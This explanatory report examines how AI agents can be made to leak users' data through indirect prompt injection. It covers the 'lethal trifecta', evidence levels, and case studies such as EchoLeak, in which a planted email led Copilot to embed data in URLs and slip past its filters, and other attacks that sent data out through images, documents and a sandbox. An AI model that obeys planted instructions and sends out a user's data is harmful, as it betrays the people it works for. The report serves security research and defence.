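# Data theft through AI agents: what has been demonstrated, and what would show how easy it is

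## What is data exfiltration by an AI agent, and what counts as demonstrating it?

Data exfiltration is the "unauthorized transfer of information from a system", according to a US government standard reproduced in OpenSSF's glossary entry *Exfiltration* (2025). A dishonest employee can do it with a memory stick, and malware can do it over a network. AI agents have opened another route. An attacker plants instructions in an email, a web page or a document. An agent that reads them while working for its user can send the user's data to the attacker, because it has the user's permissions. Security agencies and AI developers accept that this can happen, but people disagree about how concretely it has been shown and how easy it is.

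In AI safety, "exfiltration" can also mean a model copying its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) out of its developer's control. This report is about the theft of users' data.

### An assistant that reads mail

A language model by itself turns text into more text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, mail or web pages and take actions for a user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a loop in which a program prompts the model, uses the output to choose and call a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state between turns and carries out multi-step plans. Chu argues that each design choice that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to attack.

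Suppose Anna has an assistant that can search her inbox, open her stored files and send replies. She asks it which messages need an answer today. The model calls the mail tool, and the program running the model fetches the new messages and adds their text to the next prompt. Some of that text comes from strangers, since anyone who knows Anna's address can write to her. If a stranger's message contains instructions for the assistant, they will be in the same prompt as Anna's request.

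Security researchers call this prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types in the instructions himself. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in material the agent reads and doesn't need to use the system himself. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversal of roles, because the user is now the victim. Anna's case is indirect, as are nearly all the cases that follow.

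In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, gives the usual explanation of why a model would act on a stranger's instructions. Everything an agent handles ends up in one sequence of tokens (the fragments of text a model works on), and models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep the data from ever running as a command. A language model has no such division to enforce, because all it does is predict the next token from the text so far. Developers can train a model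 to rank its real instructions above anything in the data, or mark outside text as data. These measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, so the same message may work on one run and fail on the next. David C thinks there is a good chance that nothing will ever remove the weakness altogether.

How much danger Anna is in depends on the threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses a typical one, in which the attacker can put text into sources the agent reads, such as the body of an email, but cannot change the agent's own instructions or code. The attacker also knows which data fields the agent will use. This last assumption favors the attacker, because a stranger writing to Anna would usually have to guess.

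### Three conditions, and what happens without one of them

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a test for whether an agent is open to this kind of theft. The agent must have access to private data, take in untrusted content (any text or image an attacker could have supplied), and have a way to send the data out. Anna's assistant meets all three conditions through the mail tool alone, which holds her private correspondence, receives messages from strangers and sends messages.

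The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An assistant with no private data has nothing worth stealing. If it reads only text that Anna and people she trusts have written, the attacker has nowhere to plant his instructions. If it can't send anything out, it may follow the planted instructions and collect the files, but they won't reach the attacker.

In practice, developers close the outward channel. Willison (2026) calls it by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful, and vendors fixed almost all of the product flaws in his 2025 list, usually by restricting that channel. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting built on the same idea. The setting confines web browsing to stored copies of pages, turns off the agent mode and limits other features that reach outside services. It is meant to stop data from leaving, but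 planted text can still enter a conversation and spoil an answer.

OpenAI does not promise that closing the outward channel will always stop data from leaving. Connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques may leave a way out. The logic of the three conditions still holds, but "no outward channel" has to cover a lot. Willison counts any web request, including one that only loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. Closing the channel also doesn't prevent attacks that don't need data to leave, such as those NIST lists that corrupt an agent's answers or stop it from working.

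### The links that must all hold

An agent that meets the three conditions can leak data, but how likely a given attempt is to succeed depends on seven steps, all of which must work. The attacker has to plant the text. The agent has to read it, follow it, and be able to reach the data and send it. Nothing can stop the transfer on the way, and the attacker has to receive what was sent.

The table follows one message to Anna through the chain. Every figure in it is invented.

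| Link | In Anna's case | Invented chance, if all earlier links held | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text is placed | The message passes the spam filter | 95% | 95% |
| The agent reads it | Anna's request leads the assistant to open it | 50% | 47.5% |
| The agent follows it | The model acts on the planted instructions | 80% | 38% |
| It can reach the data | The assistant has access to the file the attacker wants | 60% | 22.8% |
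| It can send the data | Some outward channel is open | 50% | 11.4% |
| Nothing stops it | No filter blocks the transfer and Anna does not refuse it | 25% | 2.9% |
| The attacker receives it | The file arrives whole, at an address he still controls | 90% | 2.6% |

The overall chance is the product of the seven figures in the third column. A tester who put the message directly in front of the model and counted how often it obeyed would report 80%, while a tester who counted stolen files would report 2.6%. Both could correctly call their result an attack success rate (the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attack reached its goal) because they chose different goals. This is one reason measured rates for similar agents can differ so much.

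Some researchers record the links separately. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of layered defences, logs three things for each run: whether the attacker's exact goal came about, whether the user's own task got done, and which tool calls changed something outside the model, such as a sent message or an edited file. *DefenseComposer* (2026) needs the third record because an attack can run halfway and stop, and because the user's task may call for the very same tool. Brodt and colleagues likewise separate getting text into the model's prompt from getting a result. Models have training to refuse harmful requests, so the text may sit there without effect, though a request that resembles the agent's ordinary work may need nothing more. (Their own scheme also has seven parts, but those are stages of a wider attack, some of which an attacker may skip, so nobody should multiply them like the links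 here.)

The sixth link concerns safeguards, and a confirmation prompt can be a weaker one than it looks. Willison relays a test by the AI developer Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of those commands. Approving steps in a coding session differs from approving an outgoing email, and the figures come from the vendor of the automatic check. Still, a claim that user confirmation stops most attacks should be backed by a measurement.

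Multiplying the figures works only if each one is measured on the attempts that got past the earlier links. Suppose a filter catches 75% of all planted messages. The messages a model is most likely to follow may look the most like normal work, and the filter may miss most of those. If it catches only 25% of the messages that get that far, the sixth figure rises from 25% to 75% and Anna's total from 2.6% to 7.7%. Multiplying rates from separate experiments on different sets of messages can cause this kind of error.

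A low overall probability of theft also offers less protection if the attacker can repeat the attack. At 2.6% per mailbox, sending the same message to 1,000 people in Anna's position would yield about 26 thefts. Brodt and colleagues note that a single poisoned page or document can reach every user whose application retrieves it, without further work by the attacker. If attempts were independent, a hundred on Anna alone would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. But they often aren't independent. For example, if her assistant has no access to the file, all hundred will fail.

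Training a model to resist might cut the third figure from 80% to 8%, but the attacker could make up the difference by writing to ten times as many people. Removing one of the three conditions sets one of the figures to zero, and then sending more messages doesn't help. This is the argument for David C's advice to rely more on deterministic safeguards, which are fixed rules outside the model that limit what the system can do, than on keeping hostile text away from the model. The figure stays at zero only if the rule works, and a channel the rule overlooks makes it positive again.

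### Six levels of evidence

Attacks differ in how often they work and in how close anyone has come to showing them happen for real. Security agencies already grade the second for ordinary software flaws. CISA (2022), the US cybersecurity agency, sorts flaws into three states: no evidence of exploitation, a public proof of concept (a working demonstration that a weakness exists) and active exploitation. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, currently requires reliable evidence of use "in the wild by real attackers" for a flaw to count as actively exploited.

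The research organisation MITRE uses a similar scale in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile party has used it in a real incident. Readers can now filter the catalogue by this grade (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*).

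Both scales are too coarse for a dispute about data theft. Neither separates a researcher's word from a finding that the vendor has confirmed, or an attack on a stranger from one that cost the stranger something. A scale with six levels does:

| Level | What has happened | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Someone has argued from the design that the theft is possible | Whether any agent would really do it |
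| 1 | It has worked in a simulation, with mock mail, files and tools | Whether a real product with its safeguards would behave the same way |
| 2 | It has worked on a live product, with the tester's own account | Whether the tester's report is accurate and complete |
| 3 | The vendor has confirmed it, or someone else has reproduced it independently | Whether anyone has used it to steal |
| 4 | Someone has used it against a person or organisation that had not agreed to it | Whether any data left |
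| 5 | Records show an actual loss: whose data, and what | How often this happens |

A Level 0 argument can still be useful. The three conditions, for example, are an argument from design, and they identify the products worth testing. But the fact that Anna's assistant meets them is not evidence that anyone has taken a file from it.

Most published product research belongs at levels 2 and 3, including EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. This research uses a real product, with the tester as the victim. For level 3, the vendor should also have acknowledged that data could leave in the way the report describes. A quiet change to the product is weaker evidence, because the vendor may have had other reasons for it.

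Level 4 covers both successful and failed attacks. A hostile email that reached a stranger's assistant and achieved nothing still counts, because the stranger had not agreed to be attacked. An attack also doesn't have to go through the levels in order, since a criminal may use a method that no researcher has published.

Each level applies to one attack on one product at one time. CISA tells analysts to date their answers because the state of exploitation often changes. Dates matter even more for agents, because vendors can close a channel within days. A fix doesn't change the level of an earlier demonstration, but that level describes only the version before the fix.

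The level measures how real a demonstration is, not how often the attack works. CISA likewise warns that its own scale does not gauge how feasible or easy an exploit would be to develop. An attack that succeeds in nine out of ten simulated runs is still level 1, while a single documented theft is level 5 even if the thief had to send a million emails. Results from large tests need the same care. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on each of 13 models, in more than 250,000 attempts. That finding alone does not show whether a given model failed once or thousands of times.

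## Who says such theft is easy, who says it is hard, and what exactly do they claim?

Claims about how easy such theft is are hard to compare, because they concern different products, different years and different kinds of attacker.

### The case that it is easy

In June 2025, Willison made the best-known claim that such theft is easy. He wrote that if an agent meets his three conditions, an attacker can "easily trick it" into fetching private data and sending it out. As evidence he listed 17 products and tools, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had reported flaws of this kind since April 2023. The list shows that the weakness was clearly common, but not how many attempts the researchers needed or how many other products they tried without success. Willison himself claimed only a "very good chance" that a model would obey a planted instruction.

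He worried most about people who connect tools themselves, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to a model. A vendor can close off a way for data to leave its own product, but it can't control which tools users combine. His claim is therefore strongest for agents that users assemble themselves, and weaker for finished products whose vendors fix flaws as researchers report them.

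Some press coverage in 2026 used stronger words. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that the security firm LayerX had made all six of the AI browsing tools it tested leak data, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. Three weeks later Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. "Simple" in Horne's title describes the finished attack. An expert may spend weeks finding a trick that anyone can then copy in a minute. Horne's six out of six counts products, so the figure would be the same if the attack had worked on each one only at the twentieth try.

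Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls some successful attacks "absurdly obvious". It opens by comparing prompt injection to a drive-through customer who orders a burger and the contents of the cash drawer. That example describes direct injection, in which the attacker talks to the model himself. A stranger who wants to steal someone's files through their AI assistant has to write instructions without seeing what the assistant is doing, and he may never learn how it responded.

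Willison (2025) also rejects the common argument that a measure that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is perfect. He answers that the standard fix for SQL injection works every time if programmers apply it correctly, and that a programmer who makes a mistake can correct it and be back at 100%. When a model resists 99% of attacks, there is no such mistake to correct, and an attacker can keep trying. This argument is about the standard a defence should meet, so someone could accept it and still believe that nearly all attempts fail.

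### The case that it is hard

Early in 2026 the developer Fernando Irarrázaval ran a challenge called HackMyClaw, inviting the public to email his AI assistant and get a secret file out of it. Nobody succeeded. In the online discussion, one commenter had a gut feeling that such theft was far harder than most people think, though the problem was not solved. The commenter complained that news reports kept confusing it with the much simpler trick of getting a user to install a malicious add-on. Another replied that the difficulty depended on the attacker's skill and on the model. This commenter ran the same kind of assistant on a different model, and it gave secrets away to friends, sometimes because it had lost track of who it was talking to.

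The strongest claims that such theft is hard came from Anthropic that summer. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, quotes the company's Boris Cherny, who called its new model Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The headline of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* went further. But the article reports that the attack success rate in browser tests was zero only with extra safeguards switched on, so the headline is wrong to credit the model alone.

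Cat Wu, also of Anthropic, said in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Wu was talking about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its "auto mode", in which an automatic check approves or blocks each action so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic published supporting evidence in August. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack the agent, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded.

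"Every attack" is still too strong, even by Anthropic's own account. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted made-up attacks into real coding sessions, including some attempts at data theft. The automatic check missed 12% of the made-up attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These figures measure only the check, and a real attacker would also have to get past the model. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

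Thariq Shihipar, another Anthropic employee, wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". But Claude Code in auto mode can meet all three of Willison's conditions. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, which restricts the outward channel. The check must first recognise such a transfer, so this protection is probabilistic. Willison replied that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, although a reader pointed out to Willison that it was not a classic prompt injection.

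### Harder, but perhaps never solved

Several of the people who work most closely on the problem hold a position between these two. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to keep making attacks harder, so it trained a model to attack its own browser agent. This lets it find weaknesses before outsiders do and train the agent against them.

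David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre agrees that the weakness may be permanent, but draws the stricter conclusion that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model. He also writes that attacks may take some effort, because an attacker will probably have to refine their attempts, and the failed ones can leave traces that defenders can watch for, such as failed tool calls. Six months later, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

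Willison also moved towards this middle position in June 2026, after the HackMyClaw challenge. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Willison (2026) wrote that the labs' training did appear to make these attacks "much harder to pull off". He still would not recommend an agent for any job in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where thousands had failed.

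One could answer his 99% argument with OpenAI's comparison to scams, since people fall for scams every day and offices still use email. But a con artist who has fooled one employee has to start again with the next, whereas a planted text that works on one copy of an agent has a good chance of working on the others. If so, a failure rate that an employer could tolerate in its staff might be too high for an agent with a million users.

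### What the lack of a disaster means

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger argues that the industry has been lucky so far and is wrongly treating that luck as evidence of safety. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, and Rehberger's example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In that case, he writes, "the absence of disaster was mistaken for the presence of safety". Data had shown erosion in cold weather, but people at NASA explained it away because earlier flights had succeeded.

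He says the same thing happens gradually with AI agents. A company lets an agent act on a model's unreliable output. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the company relaxes its checks or drops human review. Competition speeds this up. Temporary shortcuts become normal practice, and people eventually forget why the checks existed. The steady stream of researchers' demonstrations is like the data on erosion, a warning that people get used to. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shared this worry and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

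Some evidence points to such a drift among users. Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests and start a quarter of their interactive sessions with the requests turned off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written standing rules to let commands through, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. But these figures don't show that the lack of a disaster caused the drift. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, and people get tired of clicking.

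The lack of news about large thefts can also be read as reassuring. Agents have many users, and passwords and company files are worth money. If stealing them through agents were easy, criminals would already have done it on a scale that made the news. It is therefore probably hard, or at least harder than stealing the same things in other ways.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the public would hear about a theft. To use invented figures, suppose someone starts out 50% confident that such theft is easy, and thinks the chance of a public scandal by now would be 90% if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. Hearing of no scandal should lower their confidence to 11%. But if victims seldom notice or report a theft, those chances might be 30% and 10%, and confidence would fall only to 44%. The smaller drop seems at least as plausible, because an agent that sends out a file uses its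 owner's own permissions and may leave nothing that looks like a break-in.

The history of SQL injection also suggests that a low number of attacks so far is weak evidence that there will be few later. According to David C, SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, by which time many websites depended on databases and few had protected themselves. He warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as companies build language models into most of their software.

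Rehberger's argument also has weaknesses. NASA kept flying with a known fault, whereas AI vendors, by Willison's count, promptly fixed almost all of the product flaws on his list. The argument is also hard to test, because any quiet period fits its prediction of quiet before the disaster. Willison did give a date, predicting "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" for 2026, and said in August that he would dearly like to be wrong.

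### Five questions inside "easy"

Calling such theft easy or hard leaves open who the attacker is, which product and version they target, how many attempts they need, how much they spend, and what they steal.

The attacker might be a specialist or someone who copies a specialist's work, and might also have help that no outsider gets. OpenAI's in-house attacking model, for example, could try each idea on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's private reasoning before choosing an attack. Attacks that are easy for that model may be too hard for an outsider.

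Products differ widely in how well they resist the same attacks. In the test Anthropic paid for, 19% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Anthropic's latest models, all without safeguards. Such results also go out of date quickly. Before Anthropic published these, OpenAI had released a new version of the automatic check used with its model.

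The number of attempts an attack needs doesn't show how much work it takes. Sending the same email a thousand times may take little money or effort, while a single attempt with a new method may take weeks of skilled work. An attack can also succeed without stealing anything. In the demonstration that OpenAI published, the agent sent a letter of resignation to the user's boss, which would be serious for the user but is not data theft.

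The table applies the five questions to Willison's "easily trick it" and Wu's "pretty much mitigated every attack". None of the questions can be answered from Wu's remark alone, so the answers for Wu come from the test that Anthropic published to support the remark.

| Question | Willison, June 2025 | Wu, July 2026, with Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| For whom? | Anyone who can put text where the agent will read it | A hired testing firm, using attacks tuned on an older model, Opus 4.7 |
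| Against what? | Any agent that meets the three conditions | Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode, with three current models |
| In how many attempts? | No number, only a "very good chance" | Ten at each of 72 scenarios |
| At what cost? | Not stated | Not stated |
| To get what? | Private data | Any of several irreversible harms, including data theft, fraud and stolen passwords |

Both claims could be true. In 2025, a stranger may have found it easy to steal data through an agent that somebody had assembled from several tools and a poorly defended model. A year later, a prepared set of attacks may have failed every time against one well-defended product. The claims conflict over an attacker who can study the current version of Claude Code and keep revising his attack. Willison's wording in 2025 implies that this attacker would succeed, while Wu's implies that he would fail. The 720 attempts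 don't show who is right, because the testers had tuned their attacks on a different model.

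## Have researchers taken data out of products that people use?

Yes, researchers have made many commercial assistants and agents send private data to an outside server, and the vendors have confirmed a good share of these findings. As far as the published reports show, the data came from the researchers' own test accounts. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security start-up Aim Security published in June 2025.

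### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail, files and chats the employee can open, adds to the prompt whatever looks relevant, and writes an answer. Outsiders can't query Copilot themselves, but they can email the employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email along with the employee's other data.

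Aim's research team, Aim Labs, spent about three months figuring out how Copilot works internally to see whether an outsider could exploit this, as Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. In January 2025, the team had a working proof of concept and told Microsoft.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email as background, followed the instructions in it and put a piece of sensitive information into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer, which sent the data to the attacker. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) lists the Microsoft protections that failed: a classifier to catch planted instructions, a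 filter to remove outside links and a rule limiting which sites Copilot's page could contact. The attack also stopped Copilot from naming the email as a source, as it normally would have. All seven steps in the chain therefore worked at least once on a live product.

Aim calls EchoLeak "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, so someone who seldom used Copilot was safer than "zero-click" suggests. Ravia's own account says a question triggers the retrieval, whereas Goldman's article describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, which would make the question unnecessary. Ravia writes that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no figure for how often.

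Ravia says the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, meaning the text given to the model at that moment. This includes the chat so far, the files and messages that Copilot has retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. It doesn't include everything the employee is allowed to open, such as a salary list that Copilot had not retrieved. Reddy and Gujral (2025) make a broader claim in *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, that the email could cause Copilot to access internal files.

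There is less evidence about what data was taken. The test email asked the model to choose the most sensitive item it could see, but Ravia doesn't name the item it chose or say how many attempts the team made. The test supports the claim that private text can reach an outsider's server, but not Ravia's statement that the attack led to a "complete compromise" of Copilot's "data integrity". In security, integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data, and Microsoft's own assessment rated the damage to integrity as low and the damage to confidentiality as high.

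Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim held back its report until 11 June, when Microsoft also published its notice. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Reddy and Gujral describe "emergency patches", which seems inconsistent with the timeline in their own paper.

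Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers. Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customer, but that any organisation with Copilot had very likely been at risk. Microsoft is in a better position to know than Aim, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the stolen data would have passed through one of its services. But Microsoft didn't say in its statement which records it had searched or how far back they went. Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack for real.

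They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, and describe it as "real-world" in their title. The attack worked on a real product but had no real victim, and they say that the early report to Microsoft prevented harm. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post about Ravia's report, saw EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Aim makes a narrower claim to be first, saying that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could take only very restricted data.

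EchoLeak belongs at level 3 of the evidence scale. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and gave it a CVE number. Reddy and Gujral's paper does not count as an independent reproduction because it relies on Aim's account of the flaw.

### What a CVE number and a severity score certify

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a unique number. The programme lets large vendors issue numbers for flaws in their own products, and Microsoft issued this one. According to a copy of the record, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April 2025 and published the entry on 11 June. According to the entry, the flaw let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network".

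A number like this is good evidence that data could be taken out of the product, because the company that issued it had good reason to dispute the finding. It doesn't show that anyone outside the company repeated the attack or used it to steal data. A real attack may also have no number, for example if the vendor regards the behaviour as a risk of using the product rather than a flaw in it.

News reports also often give a flaw's severity score, which for EchoLeak is 9.3 out of 10. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which the scorer answers eight multiple-choice questions and a formula turns the answers into a number. Four questions cover how the attack works: whether it can come over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user must do something. Another covers whether the damage spreads beyond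 the component with the flaw, and the last three cover how badly the attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data.

Scorers can disagree. The US government's National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5, as Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records. Both scorers gave the answers most favourable to the attacker on the first four questions, which yields the same figure for how exploitable the flaw is:

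8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

The database then counted only a high loss of confidentiality, which has a weight of 0.56:

6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6

The two add up to 7.5. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component, which by itself would raise the score to 8.6, and that an attacker could tamper with some data, which brings it to 9.3. These two judgements account for the 1.8-point gap, and neither concerns how likely the attack is to work. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also shows 9.3. Such entries usually repeat the vendor's score, so the same figure from several agencies should not count as several assessments.

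None of the eight questions is about how often an attack succeeds. The closest is the one about special conditions, where Microsoft and the US database both rated the complexity "low". Under the CVSS rules, this means that an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly. The question suits ordinary software, which tends to fail the same way every time, but a language model may follow a planted message on one run in five, and the only possible answers are "low" and "high". The form also has no place for the three months that Aim spent before its first success.

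A high score doesn't mean that an attack is likely either. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw that Microsoft scored 9.3, with the same eight answers as for EchoLeak. Microsoft marked it as not exploited and less likely to be exploited. A separate forecasting system, EPSS, put the chance that someone would exploit it in the next 30 days at about 0.5%. EPSS is trained on detected attacks, so it may miss thefts that look like an assistant's normal work. Still, a score of 9.3 doesn't mean that an attack is very easy or already happening.

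A vendor's verbal rating can also differ from the CVSS one. In June 2026 Varonis, a data security company, reported SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed one click from the user. Microsoft rated it critical, but its CVSS score was 6.5, which is medium on the CVSS scale. The Next Web noticed that another news story had given the US database's score as 7.5, although the database entry showed 6.5 too.

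The other fields in a record also need careful reading. On 11 June 2025, the day Aim published its working attack, EchoLeak's record listed exploitation as "none", the lowest of CISA's three states. Someone who read only this field would have learned that there was no known misuse, but not that the attack worked.

### Ten reports from September 2025 to December 2026

Researchers steadily reported similar findings after EchoLeak, and the table lists ten, on products from six companies. Willison's *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"* describes seven. *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (Ars Technica, 2026) covers Reprompt, another attack by Varonis, and *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) covers SalesBleed. The details of ReLeak come from two news reports, *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even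 have to open the email") (Antipov, 2026) and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). None of these accounts mentions data belonging to anyone outside the test.

| Report and product | Published | What the attacker controlled | What the user had to do | What left the tester's account | Vendor's response | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce, Salesforce's agents for customer records) | Sept 2025 | Text in a public enquiry form | Ask the agent about the enquiry | Details of sales contacts | Fixed it and added a control on outgoing links | 3 |
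| Fellou (AI browser) | Oct 2025 | A web page | Tell the browser to open the page | The title of a recent email | Unclear | 2 |
| Antigravity (Google's coding tool) | Nov 2025 | A web page with a programming guide | Have the agent use the guide | Code and access keys | Listed it as a "known issue" and said a fix was under way | 3 |
| Superhuman (email app) | Jan 2026 | An email | Ask for a summary of recent mail | Content of dozens of other emails | Gave it high priority and fixed it | 3 |
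| Claude Cowork (Anthropic's office agent) | Jan 2026 | Planted text | Not stated | Files the agent could see | Not stated | 2 |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Jan 2026 | A link | Click it once | Name, location and details from past chats | Fixed it | 3 |
| Copilot Cowork (Microsoft's office agent) | May 2026 | Planted text | Open a message from the agent | Download links for stored files | Not stated | 2 |
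| Claude's web fetch tool | July 2026 | A website | Have Claude visit it | Name, home city and employer | Fixed it and said it already knew | 3 |
| SalesBleed (Agentforce) | Sept 2026 | Text in a public enquiry form | Let the agent process the enquiry | Company names and deal sizes | Fixed it | 3 |
| ReLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Dec 2026 | An email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Confidential data, not described further | Fixed all three flaws | 3 |

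The level 2 ratings are provisional. Willison reports no vendor reply for the two Cowork products, and he could not tell whether Fellou's maker had fixed its flaw. A notice from any of these vendors could raise that product's rating to 3.

Hardly any of these attacks required the user to do something careless. Users asked for a summary of their mail or looked up a sales enquiry, which are normal uses of the products. The main exception is Reprompt, which required the user to click a link from a stranger, something most offices already train people to avoid. In the Copilot Cowork case, the user had to open a message, but it came from their own assistant, so ordinary caution would not have helped much.

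The data taken in these tests ranged from a single email title to the contents of dozens of messages, some of which contained financial, legal and medical information. The larger claims are often about data that nobody took in the test. Zenity Labs, the security researchers who found SalesBleed, extracted company names and deal sizes. They added that they could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach, such as contacts. That is probably right, since the same tool fetches all of it, but only a test would confirm it. Models sometimes refuse requests that look harmful, and a model that gave up two fields might still refuse to hand over a whole customer database.

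### ReLeak, the "hackers" and the "campaign"

Two days after the finders published ReLeak, TechRadar ran an article by Fadilpašić (2026), *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. The rest of its headline calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". A reader would think criminals were attacking companies, which would be at least level 4.

The "hackers" behind this "campaign" were researchers running a series of tests. The finders' own report, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), presents the three attacks as discoveries by Cato AI Labs, the research team of the security company Cato Networks. The same team found EchoLeak, and has had a new name since Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), a Brazilian summary, adds that the team created the attacks to look for weaknesses and build defences. According to Antipov, Cato knew of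 no affected customers and no real attacks when it published.

"Hacker" is a fair word for a researcher who breaks into things with permission, and security people use it that way. Ars Technica did so in its article on Reprompt, but explained in the second sentence that the hackers were "white-hat researchers" from Varonis. "Campaign" is harder to justify, because in security reporting it normally means a series of attacks by one group on real targets.

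Faisal's article contains a smaller slip of the same kind. Its introduction credits Microsoft with saying that no customers were affected, but the body says only that Cato knows of no affected customers. A statement from Microsoft would carry more weight because Microsoft can search its own servers, whereas Cato can only report what it has heard.

The ReLeak tests found three serious ways to take data out of Copilot. All three began with an email that the employee never had to open, and each sent data out through a different feature: the images in Copilot's answers, the documents it creates, and the isolated environment where it runs code. With the documents, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. According to Microsoft's documentation, the environment for running code allowed no network traffic in or out, but the test sent data out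 of it.

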